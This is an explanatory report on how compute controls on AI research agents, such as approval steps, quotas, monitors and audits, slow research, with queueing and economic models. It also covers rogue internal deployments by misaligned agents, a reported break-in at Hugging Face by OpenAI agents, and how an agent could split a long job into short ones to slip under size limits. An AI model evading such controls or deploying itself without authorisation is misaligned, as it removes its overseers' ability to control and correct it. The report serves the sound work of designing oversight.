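# What Tight Compute Controls on AI Research Agents Cost in Research Speed

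## AI research agents and the controls on their use of compute

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out steps of AI research, such as writing code, launching experiments on a company's computers and reading the results. Most are large language models connected to a code editor, a command line and other tools, and their makers often call them coding agents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all use them internally. "Compute" means processing capacity, mainly time on the specialised chips (GPUs) that train and run AI models. Companies keep these chips in large clusters that many projects share. A compute control is any rule or mechanism that limits which computing jobs an agent may run, on which machines, with which data or models, and how much compute it may use.

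Companies impose compute controls to prevent theft, sabotage and unauthorised use of their models. The controls can also slow research by making experiments wait for permission. How much they slow it depends a good deal on the stage of research at which they apply.

### One experiment, from idea to result

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built *autoresearch*, a small project in which an agent repeatedly tries to improve the program that trains a small language model. The makers of SkyPilot, an open-source tool for launching jobs on clusters, gave the project and sixteen GPUs to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and published a record of the next eight hours.

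One of the agent's early ideas was to halve the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between parameter updates. The agent edited the training program, which typically takes it half a minute. It then submitted a job request, a short file that names the type of GPU, the software to install and the command to run. A scheduler, the program that allocates a cluster's machines among its users, queues the request and starts the job once a suitable machine is free. The training run lasted five minutes. The agent then checked the model's error on text outside its training data. The error had fallen, so the agent kept the change and went on to the next idea.

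A control can apply at any of these steps. At the coding step, autoresearch lets the agent change only one file; the file that prepares the data and scores the result is read-only. A person can approve or reject a request before it reaches the scheduler. The scheduler can refuse a job or hold it until the agent's other jobs have finished. A time limit can stop the run (after five minutes in autoresearch), and someone can review the logs afterward. SkyPilot also set a limit of sixteen GPUs, but only asked the agent to keep to it. A company that didn't trust its agent would want the scheduler to enforce the limit.

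Agents inside a large company follow the same loop, but their jobs are longer. Meta (2026) described an agent that works on the models that rank its advertisements. The agent generates hypotheses, submits training jobs to the company's systems, shuts down while a job runs for hours or days, and resumes when the job ends. Before a plan starts, the agent estimates its total GPU cost, and an engineer confirms the approach and the estimate. The agent then handles routine failures without asking, and its runs pause or stop when they reach the agreed threshold. Meta says the agent let three engineers produce launch proposals for eight models, work that used to take two engineers per model. Meta reported this figure itself from a first rollout, and it does not separate the agent's contribution from how much the control slowed the work. The rollout does show that an engineer can approve several weeks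 of work at the start instead of approving each job.

### How agents differ from human researchers

A human researcher submits a limited number of jobs and goes home in the evening. The agent in SkyPilot's trial submitted about 910 five-minute experiments in eight hours, in waves of ten to thirteen. Even at two minutes per request, reviewing them would have kept more than three reviewers busy for the full eight hours.

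Parallel machines also changed how the agent searched. With one GPU, an agent tries one change at a time and checks the result before trying the next. When it had sixteen, it tested six model widths at once and saw the trend after a single round. SkyPilot's engineers suspect that a one-at-a-time search would have given up on width too early, though they only simulated the single-GPU case. If they are right, a limit on simultaneous jobs affects what an agent finds as well as how soon it finds it. Karpathy wants to go further and, according to Fortune (2026), imagines many agents exploring different experiments in parallel, more like a research community than a single doctoral student.

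OpenAI has published two sets of figures on its own researchers' use of agents. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Before June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. The median researcher was using agents worth more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. In the November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the median for October was $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile was $23,000. These sums cover running the agents but not the GPU time of the experiments they launch, which is where most compute controls apply.

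OpenAI estimated that agents working alone succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 35% of assignments to launch them. Its classification derives from Epoch AI's task list, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), in which monitoring means watching runs in progress, catching problems and restoring a run to health. OpenAI cautions that changes over time partly reflect which tasks researchers choose to hand over. As long as agents fail at most launches alone, a person will often be on hand at that step anyway, so requiring approval adds little delay. Once agents can launch runs reliably, the approval rule will be the only reason to involve a person, and the whole delay will be due to the rule.

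### Two dangers and one set of permissions

An employee might steal a model or run it for private ends. A misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developer intended, might misuse the machines it works on. Security staff have long experience of dishonest employees and very little of misaligned models, but both can cause a "rogue deployment", a deployment of a model where the safety measures are absent. Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrusted AI safely, introduced the term in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*. A rogue internal deployment is one that runs inside the developer's own datacentre. A model, an employee or an outside intruder could start one, and an employee could do so just by skipping a safety step out of laziness.

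The evaluation organisation METR uses a somewhat different test, which is whether agents are running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The lazy employee's deployment would not count under that test, because somebody knows about it. A definition that covers both cases is a model running on its developer's own machines without authorisation or without the safeguards.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to grow substantially within months. The companies could redact what they had disclosed or withdraw silently, so the assessment depends on what they were willing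 to show. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which makes it harder to regard the concern as speculative.

Access control addresses both dangers because permissions attach to an account, regardless of who or what is using it. A rule that only certain jobs may load a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stops both a thief and a misaligned agent. Redwood Research tentatively suggests that guarding against rogue insiders and outside attackers might mostly suffice against scheming models too.

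*Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* points out that companies protect themselves from users and from staff in different ways. Users are numerous but need little access, so companies can contain them with fixed, automatic limits. Engineers need broad access, but there are few enough of them that a colleague can review their code or countersign a sensitive command. According to the essay, agents need access as broad as an engineer's and are as numerous as users, so having people review their work becomes expensive.

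Readers of the essay disagreed about how much access agents need. One guessed that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit with 20% of the access. Another observed that an agent, unlike a bored employee, can request specific permission for every task with minimal slowdown. A third expected companies to prefer agents with broad access anyway because they are cheaper and easier to build. None of them had measurements. The point about requesting permission seems right but incomplete. An agent can fill in a thousand forms with little effort, but the main burden falls on the people who have to read them.

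Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* describes an arrangement that would keep much of this manageable. Agents use the cluster but do not develop its infrastructure, including the scheduler and the software that isolates jobs from one another. Like most human researchers, they submit jobs to the scheduler with a fixed set of permissions, which the infrastructure enforces. If the infrastructure is sound, quotas and access rules therefore hold whatever an agent's code contains.

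Redwood Research does not regard this as safe by itself and doubts that it will last. New hardware needs new low-level software, and faster infrastructure allows more research on the same chips, so a company has a strong reason to let agents write this code if they can. Security staff may also want a lot of new code quickly to replace products they do not trust. Agents at OpenAI already do some work of this general kind. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives their success rate in building research infrastructure as 43%, but that category is broad, and the figure does not show whether any agent is allowed to work on the scheduler.

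### The minimum safeguards proposed in 2025

In 2024 a group of international scientists called for a red line prohibiting any AI system from improving itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Read literally, that would require a person to approve a very large number of jobs. The scientists also did not specify what would count as meaningful approval. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to define it in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, after a two-day workshop with twenty participants from universities, industry, civil society and policy.

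They proposed four safeguards tied to two thresholds. A developer crosses the first when agents automate most of its internal research and engineering, meaning it would lose more productivity by giving up the agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, they argue, it should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how its systems are trained and tested, and have robust tools to detect agents that egregiously misuse compute. The second threshold is the point at which agents can rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities with little compute and little human help. Before reaching it, a developer should be ready to rapidly disclose emerging catastrophic risks to its home government, and have security strong enough to stop both people and AI systems from stealing its critical software.

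The first threshold no longer looks far off. When OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, which is not far from half. The question was hypothetical, and people may misjudge such trades.

The safeguard for compute is that developers should detect whether agents are carrying out unauthorised training runs or using large amounts of computation for research into subverting oversight. Clymer and colleagues list monitoring, compute limits on experiments and internal security among the possible tools, and they want a plan for restricting or shutting down agents that behave suspiciously. The tools must also withstand a model that tries to subvert them. The safeguard does not require a person to approve each job. A company could meet it with automatic monitoring and prompt review if these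 were good enough, and much of the disagreement about how much compute controls slow research is about whether they are.

### The controls themselves

The examples below are invented, and small on purpose. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.

| Control | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking approval | A job may not start until a person has approved it | An agent requests a run at 11 p.m.; a researcher approves it at 9.30 the next morning |
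| Quota | A cap on how much compute an agent or team may use at one time or in one period | An agent may hold eight GPUs; its ninth one-GPU job waits until another finishes |
| Restricted access | A limit on the machines, data or models that a job may use | An agent's jobs may load small test models but not the company's newest one |
| Budget | A total allowance for a project, which the agent may spend without asking until it runs out | An agent has 500 GPU-hours to study learning rates and divides them as it likes |
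| Risk-tiered autonomy | Low-risk jobs run freely; riskier classes need screening, isolation or approval | A five-minute run on a toy model starts at once; further training of the newest model needs a signature |
| Online monitor | An automatic check that an action must pass before it takes effect | A second model reads each command and holds any that would copy weights |
| Post-hoc audit | Review of what agents did after they have done it | On Mondays an engineer reads fifty job logs, picked at random from the week before |

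In the first example, the approval delay, the time from request to decision, is ten and a half hours. Most of that is waiting, since the researcher may have read the request in three minutes. A budget replaces many such decisions with one at the start. An audit causes no delay, but it cannot prevent the first bad job, only shorten the time before somebody notices it.

Companies combine these controls. An engineer approves the budget for Meta's advertising agent, and the agent's access is restricted to the code for ranking advertisements. OpenAI has sorted jobs by risk and applied its strictest security safeguards to any workload that involves its Astra models or concerns cyber capabilities.

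### Throughput and velocity

A control on compute can prevent many experiments without slowing research much. Experiment throughput, the number of experiments completed in a given time, is easy to count. But it doesn't always track research velocity, which is the rate at which an organisation turns work and compute into research progress. Over one night, SkyPilot's agent ran about ninety experiments an hour. Its first 200 or so lowered the error measure from 1.003 to 0.981, roughly three quarters of the night's gain, while the last 210 lowered it almost no further. A quota that cut off those last runs would have reduced throughput by nearly a quarter and barely changed the result, although nobody could have known beforehand which runs to cut.

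OpenAI's figures need the same care, because the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 when the company's available compute had also grown. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to keep pace with such counts, and the November figures roughly support this. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that agent running time per researcher was eleven times as high in October as in May. Over a longer period, from August 2025, OpenAI's models gained 16.4 points a year on its internal capabilities index, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured across the field since late 2024. The two indices use different benchmarks, and a model's score reflects research done months earlier, so the comparison cannot show how much the agents helped, but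 it does make it unlikely that eleven times the agent time produced close to eleven times the progress.

Counting experiments can also understate how much a control slows research. Improving a model takes several steps, from design through testing to the main training run, and a failure at any one of them can hold up the rest. If a control delays one job that twenty others depend on, the count of experiments barely changes, but the team may lose a week.

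## Models of waiting: what an approval step does to parallel experiments

When every job needs a person's approval, requests form a waiting line. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts how long the line will be and how much time a job will spend in it. The arrival rate is the number of requests that come in per hour, and the service rate is the number that one reviewer can decide per hour. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the combined service rate of all the reviewers. When it is below 100%, it is also the share of their time that reviewers spend reviewing.

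### Two hundred agents and ten reviewers

Suppose a company has 200 agents and each submits a job every two hours, so 100 requests arrive per hour. A review takes five minutes on average, so one reviewer can decide 12 requests an hour and eight can decide 96. With eight reviewers, the backlog grows by four jobs an hour, and almost 100 jobs are waiting after 24 hours.

Nine reviewers can decide 108 requests an hour, eight more than the company receives, but jobs still wait because requests arrive at irregular intervals and some reviews take longer than others. A line forms when several requests arrive together, and reviewers cannot use earlier idle time to clear it. Only spare capacity shortens the line. Nine reviewers, who can handle eight extra requests an hour, need about an hour to clear a line of eight. Ten reviewers can handle twenty extra and need 24 minutes.

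The standard model for several reviewers sharing one line is M/M/c. The two Ms stand for "memoryless": requests arrive at random moments around a steady average rate, and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The c is the number of reviewers. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed architecture for governing AI agents, applies the model to the requests that agents send to human operators. The average wait before a review starts is

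W = P / (cμ − λ)

where λ is the total arrival rate, μ is the service rate of one reviewer, and P is the probability that a new request finds every reviewer busy. With nine reviewers P is 0.76 and the denominator is 8, so the wait is 0.095 hours, or 5.7 minutes. With ten, P falls to 0.49, the denominator rises to 20, and the wait is 1.5 minutes.

| Reviewers | Requests they can decide per hour | Utilisation | Chance of having to wait | Average wait before review |
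|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 | 104% | | Grows without limit |
| 9 | 108 | 93% | 76% | 5.7 minutes |
| 10 | 120 | 83% | 49% | 1.5 minutes |
| 11 | 132 | 76% | 30% | 34 seconds |
| 12 | 144 | 69% | 18% | 14 seconds |

Adding a tenth reviewer increases capacity by 11% and cuts the wait by about three quarters. Waits rise steeply as reviewers get busier, which is easiest to see in the formula for a single reviewer. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) splits this formula into three factors: the average review time, a factor for how much review times vary, and a congestion factor. The congestion factor is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the utilisation, or the share of time the reviewer is busy. It equals 1 at 50% utilisation, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Cutting the reviewer's idle time from 10% to 5% therefore roughly doubles the wait.

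*Coping with Time-Varying Demand When Setting Staffing Requirements for a Service System* (Green, Kolesar and Whitt, 2006) explains a rule of thumb for staffing telephone call centres that can also be used to choose the number of reviewers. The arrival rate multiplied by the average review time gives the average number of busy reviewers, here 8.3. The rule adds a safety margin proportional to the square root of that number. With a margin of twice the square root, the company needs fifteen reviewers, and only two or three requests in a hundred have to wait. Ten times as many agents would need about 102 reviewers, not 150, because fluctuations in workload partly cancel out in a larger pool. One shared pool therefore needs fewer reviewers than separate reviewers for each team, provided that any reviewer can judge any team's jobs.

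Little's law states that the average number of items in a system (L) equals the rate at which they arrive (λ) times the average time each spends there (W), or L = λW. With nine reviewers, W is 10.7 minutes, including the review itself, so about 18 jobs are waiting or under review at any moment. The law follows from computing a day's total delay in two ways. Each pending job adds one minute of delay per minute, so the total equals the average number of pending jobs times the length of the day. It also equals the number of jobs that arrive that day times the average delay of each. Equating the two and dividing by the length of the day gives L = λW.

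Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, point out that the law holds regardless of the number of reviewers, the order in which they take requests and the spread of review times. It is exact over any period that begins and ends with no requests pending, even if the arrival rate changes in between. A company can thus estimate its average approval delay by dividing the average number of pending requests by the number that arrive per hour. If 100 requests arrive per hour and 50 are pending on average, the average delay is half an hour.

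The staffing figures so far assume that reviewers are on duty at all hours. If they work one eight-hour shift while the agents run all day, 2,400 requests a day bring 200 hours of reviewing. That would fill the whole shift for 25 people, so the company needs more than 25. Jobs that agents submit outside the shift wait about eight hours on average for it to start, by which time 1,600 requests have built up. Twenty-six reviewers would clear that backlog about half an hour before the shift ends.

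All this assumes that agents keep submitting requests while their earlier ones are pending. Computer scientists call such a system open. In a closed system, each user waits for an answer before making the next request. Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter compared the two on web servers and databases in *Open Versus Closed*, and found that the average response time could be ten or more times as long in the open system at the same load.

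Agents that stop and wait for approval form a closed system, so the backlog can never exceed one job per agent. If each agent needs two hours between receiving a decision and making its next request, the eight reviewers who fell further behind every hour would instead reach a steady state under the M/M/c assumptions. They would handle about 92 jobs an hour, with an average wait of about six minutes. Even with that short wait, the company would lose eight experiments in every hundred. With a single day shift, the loss would be far greater because nearly all the agents would have stopped about two hours after the reviewers left. A short queue is therefore weak evidence that approval barely slows research. The company also has to estimate how many jobs the agents would have submitted without the approval step.

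### Chains of dependent experiments

An approval step slows research most when each experiment builds on the result of the last. If an experiment takes R minutes to run and approval adds D minutes, including the wait and the review, the chain completes one step every R + D minutes instead of every R minutes. It therefore runs at R/(R + D) of full speed.

With ten reviewers, the delay D is 6.5 minutes. A chain of five-minute experiments then runs at 5/11.5, or 43%, of full speed. One-hour experiments run at 90%, and a 24-hour run loses less than 0.5%. Shorter experiments slow down more because they incur the same delay more often.

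*Running Karpathy's autoresearch on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (Belio, 2026) describes a real chain of this kind. The software company Red Hat let an agent run autoresearch unsupervised for 24 hours, and it completed 198 five-minute experiments, each building on the last change that had helped. Waiting 6.5 minutes for each approval would have added more than 21 hours. The formula slightly exaggerates this slowdown because it counts only training time. Each step took a little over seven minutes including the agent's other work, so the chain would have run at about 53% of full speed rather than 43%.

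These figures suggest requiring approval only for large jobs. Suppose that of every 100 jobs, 95 are five-minute runs on one GPU and five are day-long runs on eight GPUs. The five large jobs use more than 99% of the compute. Four reviewers on duty around the clock could spend half an hour on each large job instead of five minutes, and the total delay would average about 36 minutes. A day-long run would take about 2.5% longer, and small jobs would not be delayed. Compared with approving everything, the company would need fewer than half as many reviewers, and each large job would get six times as much review time.

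But size is a poor measure of danger, because a five-minute job is long enough to copy a model's weights or send data outside the company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead proposes risk tiers based on consequences, with people reviewing actions that are irreversible, novel or high-impact, or that reach outside the organisation. Under such a rule, a small job that loads the newest model's weights needs approval, while a long run on a toy model may not. The time saved then depends on how many small jobs need approval. If only a few do, most chains of experiments still run at full speed.

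An agent can also split a large job into small ones. A 24-hour training run can become 288 five-minute runs, each of which loads the model that the previous one saved. A limit on the size of single jobs would miss all of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a design for institutions that have to review AI output, combines a size limit on each submission with an allowance for each identified submitter in each period. A cluster could similarly add up GPU-hours over a day or a week and require approval once the total passes a threshold. The total should be counted by project rather than by agent, since otherwise 288 agents could run one piece each. Splitting is more a reason to change the definition of "large" than to change the approval policy, and a scheduler that already records who uses which machines has most of the information needed to calculate the total.

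### When the delay costs no throughput

If the GPUs are already full, an approval step need not reduce the number of experiments. Suppose a job would wait forty minutes for a free GPU anyway. If the scheduler holds its place in the queue while a reviewer reads the request, a 6.5-minute approval adds no delay. If the company requires approval before the job joins the queue, the GPUs stay busy with other jobs and finish just as many experiments, but this job finishes 6.5 minutes later. That delay matters if other jobs depend on it.

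Independent jobs can fill the gap in the same way, and Little's law gives how many are needed. SkyPilot's setup of sixteen GPUs running five-minute experiments can finish 3.2 jobs a minute. With an approval delay of 6.5 minutes, about 21 requests must be pending at all times to keep the machines busy. The agent has to write those requests before it knows the results of the sixteen experiments still running. This is easy when the agent is testing a range of model sizes it chose in advance, but much harder when it has found something promising and each result determines what to try next.

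An agent that prepares many proposals in parallel still cannot run more experiments than its reviewers approve. At five minutes per review, those sixteen GPUs would keep sixteen reviewers fully occupied. A company that wants to approve every short job is limited less by the delay than by the number of reviewers it is willing to pay.

### Approving experiments in batches

Batch approval reduces both the delay and the reviewers' workload. A reviewer approves n experiments together, so the chain incurs the delay D once per group and runs at nR/(nR + D) of full speed. With the same 6.5-minute delay, five-minute experiments run at 88% of full speed when approved in groups of ten, compared with 43% when approved one at a time. A plan for ten experiments takes longer to review than a single request, however. If the review takes fifteen minutes and the wait is still 1.5 minutes, the speed drops to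 75%, but each experiment needs only 1.5 minutes of a reviewer's time instead of five. The 200 agents would then generate enough work for two and a half reviewers instead of more than eight.

When jobs are independent, the reviewer can read all the code before any of them run. When each experiment builds on the last, the code for the seventh doesn't exist until the sixth has finished, so the reviewer has to approve a range of permitted changes. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes this as a declared envelope. The agent does routine work within the envelope on its own, and asks a person when it is uncertain or the stakes are high. Meta's engineers similarly confirm a plan and its estimated cost before the advertising agent starts work. How well this kind of approval protects against harm depends on how tightly the limits are set. An approval that covers one editable file, small test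 models and a fixed number of GPU-hours leaves little room for harm, while an approval for "ten experiments to improve training" leaves a great deal.

A company can also lose the benefit of batching approvals by waiting for batches to fill. An agent that submits a job every two hours takes eighteen hours to submit ten, and the first job waits all that time for review. It is better for the agent to propose all ten together, or for the reviewer to check whatever is pending at fixed times.

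### How much parallel work research can absorb

Whether more parallel experiments can make up for slower chains depends on how far research can be divided. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes, as growth models commonly do, that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by a constant proportion, in its case about 68%. It also notes that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might use up the easily divided tasks first, after which adding more researchers would help less.

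In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Epoch AI), Trammell (2026) argues that the constant proportion cannot hold without limit. His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to identify, build and test each improvement, and this usually takes several rounds. A field can absorb only so much research effort at any given time. That limit rises with what Trammell calls "parallelization technology", the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Unless these improve as fast as the number of agents grows, additional agents contribute less and less.

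He gives two reasons for the ceiling in AI research. First, experiments have serial depth, meaning that some computations must wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments in parallel, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each sequence. Second, researchers have to coordinate so that they pursue different ideas and learn from one another's results. Agents can coordinate more easily because they can share code and logs instantly and start from the same context. But they also tend to share biases much more than a group of human researchers would, so a hundred copies of one model may propose much the same experiments.

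Approval adds to the serial depth, and neither more GPUs nor faster ones shorten the wait. If a five-minute experiment took only two and a half minutes, a 6.5-minute approval for each experiment would leave the chain at 28% of its speed without approvals, instead of 43%. The ceiling on useful parallel work also weakens the case that independent jobs can hide the delay. They keep the machines busy, but if the agents are already near that ceiling, many of the extra experiments will duplicate others or answer unimportant questions. Research then slows down even though throughput stays level.

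The ceiling can also reduce how much a control slows research, since a quota that prevents only superfluous experiments has little effect on progress. Which effect is larger depends on how close agents already are to the ceiling, which Trammell says researchers have barely studied. He suggests giving ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Repeating the test with an artificial approval delay would directly show how far extra parallel work makes up for slower chains.

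### Assumptions that real review breaks

The M/M/c figures assume a steady average rate of requests, but agents' requests are often less regular. If a cluster fails and all 200 agents resubmit their jobs when it returns, ten reviewers face 200 requests at once. The reviewers can handle 120 requests an hour, so if new ones keep arriving at 100 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 20 an hour and takes ten hours to clear. If the agents instead wait for decisions before sending new requests, the reviewers finish in an hour and forty minutes. Green and colleagues warn against setting staff levels by the long-run average because it leaves too few people on duty at the peaks.

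Review times may also vary more than the model allows. Suppose nine requests in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes 32. The average is still five minutes, but with a single reviewer, jobs wait about twice as long on average as they would under the exponential assumption, because they are more likely to wait behind a very long review. With many reviewers, the chance of waiting changes much less, though the jobs that do wait may wait considerably longer. Putting difficult requests in a separate queue would keep easy ones from waiting behind them. Schroeder and colleagues found that this variation matters much less in closed systems.

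The assumption that reviewers work at a constant pace is probably the least realistic. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who glances at each piece of AI work, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it properly only if that chance exceeds a threshold. Time spent on one item delays every other item in the line, so the sensible threshold rises as the line grows. In one of their numerical examples, the threshold rises from about 11% to 33% as riskier work becomes more common, so the reviewer skips more checks when more of the work is faulty. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and similarly finds that requiring more approvals can make a system less safe. Queueing formulas with a fixed review time may therefore overstate the delay at a busy company, because its reviewers shorten the line by reading less.

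A company can prevent this only by deciding beforehand what to do when requests exceed the reviewers' capacity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. Once requests exceed it, the system must let the delay grow, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Besanson wants the system to refuse requests automatically if nobody can answer in time, because approving them by default would remove the control whenever the queue was long. Either rule keeps the reviews careful but slows research, especially when the agents are busiest.

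## Models of research output when compute is limited

An approval step slows research by making jobs wait, and quotas and monitoring can slow it by leaving less compute for experiments. Economists model this kind of loss with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. In AI research, the inputs are compute and labour from people or agents. The output is the speed of algorithmic progress, or how quickly researchers find ways to get the same capability from less compute.

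### Labour and compute as inputs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use an equation of this form:

speed = θ × A^φ × F^p

A is the quality of the algorithms found so far, and φ determines whether further proportional gains get harder to find as A rises (φ below 1) or easier (φ above 1). θ is a scaling constant. F is research effort, and p, which is at most 1, discounts effort that runs in parallel. If p is 0.5, quadrupling the effort only doubles the speed.

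The simplest formula for F is the Cobb-Douglas form:

F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ)

K is the compute available for experiments, L is labour, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute. Economists call γ the elasticity of effort with respect to compute, because a 1% cut in compute reduces effort by about γ%. If γ is 0.5, halving compute reduces effort by 29%, however much labour the company has. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used this form for scientists working with computers, and discussed a more general form in case scientists are harder to replace than this one implies.

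That more general form has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F = [γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding labour alone raises output only up to a ceiling. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ equals 1. At σ = 0, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so surplus labour adds nothing.

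If a company limits compute, σ matters more or less depending on how much labour the company has. The table shows how much research slows when compute halves and labour stays the same, with equal weights on both inputs and p set to 1.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Slowdown with today's labour | Slowdown with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 27% | 3% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 29% | 29% |
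| 0.83 | 30% | 40% |
| 0.71 | 31% | 46% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

With today's labour, all but the most extreme values give nearly the same estimate of the slowdown. Once agents have multiplied the labour, the estimates range from almost no slowdown to a slowdown of one half. If compute and labour are complements, the same quota therefore slows research more as the company adds agents.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They first used compute itself as the input. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which implies that compute and labour are substitutes. This gave a σ of 2.58. They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest model. Because those models kept growing, the cost of each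 such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which implies that labour could not replace them. This second estimate of σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Neither number is reliable. They come from 27 observations, many of them partly guesswork. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments, nearly the reverse of the assumed split.

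### Estimates of the slowdown

A company doesn't need to estimate σ if it only asks how research speed responds to compute under given conditions. If speed is proportional to compute raised to the power ε, cutting compute by a factor of k slows research by a factor of k^ε.

One estimate from an online forum on AI safety is that cutting compute to a fifth would about halve the speed of algorithmic progress if the human researchers stayed the same. Solving 5^ε = 2 gives an exponent of 0.43. The same exponent follows from AI researchers' survey answers for the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of rapid AI progress. In the accompanying *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Kokotajlo and Lifland reasoned that making coding a hundred times faster would speed up algorithmic progress only about five times, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and interpret the results.

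For fully automated research, the forum estimate is that a fivefold cut in compute makes progress 3.5 times slower, an exponent of 0.78. Progress depends more on compute here than in human-led research because compute runs the researchers as well as their experiments. A company that loses four fifths of its compute keeps all its human staff but only a fifth of its agents. The forecaster started from exponents of 0.5 for experiments and 0.5 for labour, then halved the labour exponent to 0.25 because losing parallel workers does less harm than slowing every worker down. The total of 0.75 implies a slowdown of 3.3 times, which the forecaster rounded up to 3.5, partly because experiments may matter more once labour is plentiful.

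Spending patterns lead to a similar conclusion. A company that minimises its costs will move money from salaries to chips until the last dollar spent on each achieves the same amount. At that point, each input's share of spending equals its exponent in the formula for research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute's share at 59% to 75% and used an exponent of 0.67. The lower figure comes from OpenAI's reported spending for 2024, which was $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries. As agents replace people, money moves from salaries to running agents, and compute's share approaches 100%. The exponent for effort then approaches 1, although a value of p below 1 would keep the exponent for speed lower. The method assumes that companies choose well, and if they misjudge, their spending reflects only what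 they believe about the value of compute.

A second forum estimate comes from a simulation of a developer whose research is becoming fully automated. When compute for experiments, agents and final training runs is each cut tenfold, the developer takes a median of about six times as long to get from one level of capability to another, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. At first capabilities grow a tenth as fast, because training runs accumulate compute at a tenth of the rate. Growth then partly recovers, since better software makes each remaining unit of compute more useful. But the developer needs better software to reach the same capability on less hardware, and those extra improvements are harder to find.

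Ten to the power of 0.78 is about six, so the two estimates for automated research imply the same exponent. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the first estimate depends more on compute due to the loss of agents, which has little influence in the simulation. The simulation also includes final training runs, which the first estimate leaves out. When the cut comes two years before agents can do all the coding, the simulation's median falls to about five times, an exponent of 0.70.

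*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast a company should develop AI when safety research may lag behind, assumes an exponent of 0.5. The table shows how much research would slow under each exponent if compute halved.

| Basis of the estimate | Exponent | Slowdown if compute halves |
|---|---|---|
| Forum estimate, human researchers | 0.43 | 26% |
| *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (assumed) | 0.50 | 29% |
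| Ho and Whitfill, spending shares, with p = 1 | 0.67 (0.59 to 0.75) | 37% (34% to 41%) |
| Forum estimate, automated researchers | 0.78 | 42% |
| Simulation of an automated developer | 0.78 (0.54 to 0.90) | 42% (31% to 46%) |

These figures are judgements, inferences from budgets, or outputs of models that contain such judgements. None comes from observing a company before and after it lost compute. In all of them, progress falls by a smaller proportion than compute, and most of the disagreement is about how far automation has gone.

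### Monitoring overhead and a halved quota

Suppose a company uses 30% of its research compute to run agents and the other 70% mainly for experiments. Suppose also that monitoring adds 20% to the compute its agents need, which is the overhead OpenAI has reported for its own monitoring. The same work would then take 106% of the original compute. If total compute is fixed and the company cuts all its work in proportion, it can do 1/1.06 as much, or about 5.7% less. Progress is then about 4% slower with an exponent of 0.78 and 2.5% slower with an exponent of 0.43.

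The company could instead take all the compute for monitoring from experiments, or keep the experiments and run a sixth fewer agents. With the forum's exponents of 0.5 for experiments and 0.25 for parallel agents, either choice slows progress by between 4% and 5%.

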